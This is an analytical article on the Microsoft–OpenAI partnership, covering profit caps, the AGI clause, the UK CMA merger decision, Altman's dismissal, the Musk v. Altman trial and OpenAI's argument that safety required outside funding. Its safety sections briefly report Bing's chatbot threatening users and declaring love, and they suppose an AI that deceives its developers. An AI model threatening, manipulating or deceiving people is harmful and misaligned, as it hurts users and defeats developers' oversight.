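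The documents that Fortune saw also showed how OpenAI would divide its profits. Some early investors would get their money back first. Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it reached $92 billion. Neither the court order nor the CMA's published decision gives these percentages, but the documents were right about the secret $2 billion and the total cap, so the percentages are probably reliable. Kahn added the $13 billion to the $92 billion and concluded that OpenAI would owe Microsoft $105 billion. That may count the $13 billion twice, since the order lists no separate right to repayment.

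Some reports described the 49% as a share of ownership. Mathews and Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, repeated a Semafor report that Microsoft would hold 49% of OpenAI, other investors another 49% and the nonprofit 2%. The official records don't support this. The court and the CMA both describe capped economic interests. When those interests were converted into ordinary shares in 2025, OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at 32.5% before recent funding rounds.

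Microsoft said that it "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was only entitled to a share of profits (Bass and Nylen, 2023, *Microsoft says it's not an OpenAI shareholder*). OpenAI's website had called Microsoft a "minority owner" until December 2023, when it changed this to a minority economic interest, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Redefines Relationship With Microsoft On Updated Website*. The new label was more accurate, but a right to almost half of a company's profits for many years is much of what people usually mean by ownership.

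Microsoft also earned money outside the caps by selling OpenAI's models and, as Hood had expected in 2019, cloud services. It could collect this money before OpenAI became profitable. Quartz reported from the trial that Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, put the company's total revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion.

### The AGI exception

The AGI exception was meant to keep the most important technology from Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it to the July 2019 announcement. By 2023 OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to the OpenAI statement quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, and Microsoft's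 licenses and other commercial terms would not apply to such a system.

The Information later reported a condition that was missing from OpenAI's statement. According to The Decoder, the contract also required an AGI system to generate the maximum returns due to early investors, around $100 billion, which is close to Microsoft's own $92 billion. If the report is right, the exception would have protected the mission only after investors had earned nearly everything they could, and a powerful but unprofitable system would have stayed within Microsoft's license.

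One source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. But GeekWire and Transformer report that Microsoft would have lost access if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. The CMA confirmed that the AGI exception existed and that OpenAI kept exclusive rights to the excluded technology, but did not explain in its published decision who could invoke the exception or when.

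### A veto but no board seat

Microsoft had some formal power over OpenAI from the beginning. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, investors who had supplied a majority of the money had to approve major decisions, including changing the company's structure, paying out money to partners, and merging or dissolving the company. Microsoft had supplied 85%, which gave it an effective veto, GeekWire reported. Altman's 2022 plan to remove the nonprofit from control would therefore probably have needed Microsoft's consent.

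The 2019 and 2021 agreements also let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never did so, and it gave up the right in the 2023 agreements, just as it was investing more than three times as much as before. The CMA did not explain why, but both companies had reasons to look independent. According to Bass and Nylen, Microsoft wanted to assure investors and customers that it did not rely too heavily on one partner, and OpenAI did not want people to think it was an outpost of Microsoft.

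Wetter testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" and no role on the board. He also confirmed that Microsoft's approval rights covered OpenAI's later conversion into a public benefit corporation, which meant Microsoft could block it.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not consult Microsoft. Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

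By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to support Altman, and on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire him. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Scott publicly confirmed the next morning that Microsoft would take any of them. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team, including matching their pay and the stakes they had been promised, would cost about $25 billion. On Tuesday evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that a new board would replace most of the old one.

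Microsoft also gave its opinion on possible new directors. In text messages that Musk's side filed as exhibits, Altman asked Nadella whether one candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella replied "No". Scott gave one person a "strong strong no". GeekWire described this as close to a "shadow veto". Nadella testified that he had opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He said Altman and other insiders had asked for his views, which the board could have ignored.

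The messages partly support him. Smith called Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway. However, neither Greene nor Gordon got a seat, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined later.

The nonprofit's board used its control of OpenAI to dismiss the chief executive against the wishes of the company's largest investor. But the board could not stop the staff from leaving, and if they had left, it would have controlled a company with few employees. Microsoft's offer would have let them leave together without losing their money. Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so the team could probably have continued much of its work there.

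### The UK merger decision

After Altman's return, Microsoft's executives debated whether to take a place on the board. They wanted to watch their investment more closely but worried that this would attract regulators. Microsoft accepted a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Germany's competition authority had already found in November 2023 that the investment would give Microsoft a "material competitive influence", but it did not review the deal because OpenAI did too little business in Germany. On December 8, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority invited comments on the partnership (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023).

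UK law distinguishes material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy, from de facto control, the ability to determine it. The CMA believed that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, but it was too late to review that step. It could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA had not investigated in 2019 because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft briefed the CMA on the new deal in February 2023, the CMA decided that the level of influence had not changed.

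In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. It looked at three sources of power:

- **Investment:** Microsoft's formal rights were mostly ordinary investor protections, but it had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy.
- **Computing:** Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its control of supply, and this had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds.
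- **Intellectual property:** In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

The CMA also found that OpenAI often acted on its own, choosing which models to develop, raising money from other investors and seeking computing elsewhere. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, in direct competition for Microsoft's business customers. On Altman's dismissal, the CMA judged that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". It thought he might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff had also played an important part.

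The CMA's decision helps Microsoft less than it appears to, because it leaves open whether Microsoft had de facto control in 2023, when OpenAI depended on Microsoft more. The CMA assessed the partnership "in its current form", after OpenAI had found new investors and the companies had loosened Microsoft's exclusive right to supply computing in January 2025. It gave particular weight to the loosening of that right. The CMA also did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, and it redacted so much of the evidence that outsiders cannot check how close the case was.

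OpenAI changed its position during the CMA's inquiry. It first said that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it, although Microsoft later acknowledged material influence. In September 2024 OpenAI described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", which the CMA redacted, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI had a motive for the new account, because it was seeking to restructure and complained that Microsoft was using its rights over the restructuring as leverage. But the companies' internal documents fit the later account better than the first denial, because the CMA found repeated examples in them of Microsoft influencing what OpenAI did.

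## Whether safety required the money, and what courts and later deals settled

OpenAI has long defended its deals with investors as necessary for making AGI safe. Its statements from 2018 to 2023 contain four premises:

1. **AGI would require billions of dollars of computing.** In March 2019 OpenAI said it would need to invest that much "in upcoming years" in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff.
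2. **A careful lab had to be among the leaders.** OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating for safety would not be enough.
3. **Donations could not pay for this.** Altman (2023), in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, wrote that when OpenAI realized how much scale mattered, it also realized that it could not raise enough money as a nonprofit.
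4. **The investors' terms left safety first.** Altman wrote in the same essay that the nonprofit could override commercial interests and even cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

OpenAI also argued that sales would help pay for safety research and that it would learn how to make models safe by releasing them. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to deploy increasingly powerful systems and "gain experience with operating them in the real world". He thought a gradual transition to a world with AGI would be better than a sudden one.

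OpenAI needed billions only because it intended to build the most advanced models, and building those models would help safety only if investors didn't push the company to cut corners.

### The cost of staying in front

OpenAI was right that costs would grow enormously. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3 at most at about $12 million, while Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. According to the documents that Fortune saw in January 2023, OpenAI expected to spend about $416 million on computing and data in 2022. In October 2025 it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing from Azure.

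Even Musk had told OpenAI in 2018 that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. He was wrong about the timing, since OpenAI built GPT-3 and ChatGPT while spending far less.

The nonprofit's lifetime donations of around $135 million would have covered only about a third of OpenAI's 2022 computing budget. Part of the shortfall, though, came from a pledge that the funders never fulfilled. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, OpenAI argued at trial that Musk had never given the $1 billion he promised. That sum would have matched Microsoft's 2019 investment and could probably have paid for GPT-3, but it could not have replaced Microsoft's $10 billion in 2023.

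In Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), William Savitt, who represented OpenAI at the trial, called the AI industry "a textbook example" of a field in which donations can't supply the money a nonprofit's mission needs. He was speaking as an advocate, but the figures support his claim. It's less clear that the money had to come from Microsoft. Nadella testified that nobody else would fund OpenAI, which is more plausible for 2019 than for 2023, when Amazon and Google committed billions to Anthropic, a smaller competitor.

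### Leading and racing

Critics of the second premise say that OpenAI sped up the race it was worried about. In 2019, OpenAI said it would merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race in which safety would be hard to prioritize.

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, using a model from OpenAI. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. The company had shown similar technology in 2021 but mostly kept it from the public, partly to protect its reputation. Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Within days, users published conversations in which Bing's chatbot made threats or declared its love, and Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns.

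Altman published his essay less than three weeks later. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If AI development stalled while computing hardware kept accumulating, someone could later use it all at once to make a sudden leap, a danger researchers call compute overhang. Steady progress would avoid this and give governments time to regulate.

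This argument is reasonable for a lab that doesn't affect the supply of hardware, but OpenAI was increasing that supply. Microsoft built it a series of supercomputers, and ChatGPT's success led other companies to buy far more AI chips. Near-term progress may have reduced the overhang, but it also created demand that made more hardware available for later systems.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to deal with climate change later. He asked whether OpenAI's "bottom line" would bias it toward waiting for a final proof of danger that would never come. He also noted that competitors had matched OpenAI's earlier advances within months. If leads are that short, a careful lab can't easily use its lead to slow down.

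Google had the researchers, money and chips to build powerful models, so there would probably have been a race even without OpenAI. But the Bing launch is strong evidence that the partnership sped up the race, and Nadella said he wanted to provoke Google.

### Why Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela. Some of them had led the work on GPT-3. The founders presented the new company as focused on safety.

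The Financial Times reported in 2021, citing two people familiar with the move, that the group had disagreed with OpenAI about its direction after the first Microsoft investment. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, Dario Amodei denied that he had left because of the deal or because he opposed commercialization, saying he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said he cared about how a company commercialized its work and whether he could trust the people in charge. He thought it was more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to argue with someone else's.

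These accounts do not conflict much, because people can accept a deal and still dislike what their employer does afterwards. Amodei also had a reason not to blame corporate investment, since Anthropic sells its models and took money from Amazon and Google. His choices since leaving OpenAI support much of its case, because he too decided that safety research needed the most advanced models and that building them needed outside capital. But he evidently doubted that OpenAI was as careful as its argument required, and his departure gave it another competitor.

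### Whether safety came first

The claim that sales would pay for safety research was mostly a hope during this period. OpenAI's 2022 revenue was under $30 million, while its expected spending was more than $500 million, according to documents Fortune saw. Investors were funding both the research and the sales effort.

OpenAI had better evidence that it learned from releasing its models. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what its staff found in nearly two years of running the API. They had worried most about political disinformation, but they caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 in a much wider range of ways, such as writing spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. They had limited the length of the model's output to prevent disinformation, then found in a pilot study that the limits had little effect on violations. They also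 found that existing academic tests often missed the risks they saw in practice, so they built their own.

The same staff reported that safety work could be good for business. OpenAI had trained its InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions as part of its long-term research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want. Developers "overwhelmingly" preferred them to the original GPT-3. But the staff warned that safety and commercial goals would not always coincide, because more powerful systems might take longer to evaluate, delaying profits. They promised to invest in safety even when it conflicted with commercial value.

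These lessons are specific, and some count against OpenAI's earlier guesses, which makes the lessons more credible. But they mainly concern spam, abuse and offensive text. An AI system that could deceive its developers would be a different kind of problem, and mistakes with it might be much harder to correct after release.

OpenAI made its clearest promise about that problem in July 2023, when it announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

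Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike, one of the eight people credited with writing the 2022 post, said on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power.

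The team no longer existed, and Leike and Fortune's sources agreed that computing power was short. This is the most direct evidence that safety did not come first, because OpenAI had chosen the commitment itself. OpenAI could still say that the four years had barely begun, and it had not explained publicly how it would measure the 20%. The evidence also doesn't show that Microsoft was responsible, because the researchers were competing for scarce computing power with OpenAI's own products.

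In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 with an unreleased version of GPT-4. The companies' joint safety board was supposed to approve such releases but had not approved this one. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had used an early version without the board's review.

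Though the Bing test was small and nobody has reported serious harm from it, it shows a weakness in Altman's fourth premise. He relied on the nonprofit's power over the company, but Microsoft had its own copy of the technology and its own products. The nonprofit could not cancel the test because it did not know about it.

The nonprofit's board used its main power when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the mechanism for keeping OpenAI accountable was "the one that lost". That describes the result fairly, though the board had not cited a particular danger from AI when it dismissed him.

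### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that he withdrew that case in June without explanation and filed a similar one in federal court in August. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring while the case continued. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025), she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust.

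A charitable trust is property that someone gives for a particular charitable purpose, which the recipient has a legal duty to follow. Musk claimed that he had given OpenAI money on the condition that it stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He also accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of fraud and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of knowingly helping them break the trust.

OpenAI asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. It argued that Musk's donations had not created a trust because he gave them for its general purposes. It also argued that he could not sue over most of the money because he had sent it through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose managers legally own what donors put in.

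On January 15, 2026, the judge rejected these arguments in an order published by FindLaw. She held that a donor could sue to enforce a trust, even after giving through an intermediary, and that the evidence on Musk's two conditions was genuinely in dispute. She dismissed two claims against Microsoft but kept the claim that it had aided a breach. The evidence included Scott's 2018 email about the donors, the executives' 2020 notes, and Altman's 2022 plan to remove the nonprofit from control. At this stage she had to read the evidence in Musk's favor, so she decided only that his claims deserved a trial.

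She also left open when Musk had discovered the alleged wrong. He said he had not understood it until the $10 billion deal of 2023. If he had known, or should have known, before August 2021, his fraud claim would be too late.

Musk dropped his fraud claims before the trial, according to AllMind's *US judge dismisses Musk's fraud claims in OpenAI case at his request*. The jury heard his claims that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided them. Musk wanted the court to remove both men from their positions, undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and return the gains to the nonprofit. GeekWire reported that his expert put those gains at up to $134 billion and that the judge questioned the figure.

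The defense relied heavily on Musk's September 2020 tweet about the GPT-3 license. Russell Cohen, Microsoft's lawyer, told jurors the tweet proved that Musk already thought, years before he sued, that OpenAI had broken the alleged promises.

On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims the same day (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

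The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI made a charitable promise to Musk or broke one. Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, suggested otherwise when she told Litigation Daily that the argument about timing "largely overlapped" with the defense on the merits and that the jury had agreed. The evidence did overlap, but jurors could conclude that Musk knew by 2021 about the conduct he was suing over without deciding whether it was wrongful, and Cohen's argument about the tweet did not depend on whether it was.

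At trial, Nadella said the partnership had created one of the largest nonprofits in the world. Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that he did not know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants, research or open-source technology it had produced, GeekWire reported. Nadella does not run the nonprofit and may have missed some of its work, though he had been its most important partner for seven years.

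Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). He needed permission to appeal right away because other parts of the lawsuit were unfinished, including his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. By May 22 he had asked for permission, and OpenAI had opposed the request. In July the judge issued an order that could lead to a hearing on the antitrust claims, though she had been skeptical of them (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

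### The new terms of 2025 and 2026

While the lawsuit continued, the companies replaced most of the terms in dispute. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold. Microsoft received about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). That was more than the $92 billion it could have earned under its original caps, and its return was no longer capped.

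The change replaced the charity's right to everything above the caps with a share of any success. If the old caps had totaled $250 billion, the charity would do better with 26% of the shares only if lifetime payouts stayed below about $340 billion.

By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. If it paid out that much, the old formula would have left the charity about $600 billion, while OpenAI's lawyers valued the charity's actual stake at roughly $200 billion. The real difference is probably smaller, since later investments had raised the total of the caps, and investors might have paid less for capped returns. But OpenAI had designed the cap for the case in which the company became enormously valuable, and it gave up the surplus in that case.

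The 2025 agreement also weakened the AGI exception. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reached AGI, and an independent panel would have to verify a claim that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

The companies changed the terms again on April 27, 2026, the day the trial opened. OpenAI said that Microsoft's license would be "non-exclusive" and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Amazon moved to offer OpenAI's models the next day. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Reaching AGI would therefore no longer end the payments, and Willison treats this as the end of the AGI clause. The new contract also caps how much revenue OpenAI shares with Microsoft,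 at $38 billion according to The Information.

Microsoft kept OpenAI's business after losing its exclusive rights. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft, about 11% of its total, in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026. That was more than Microsoft's revenue from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses and Surface computers.
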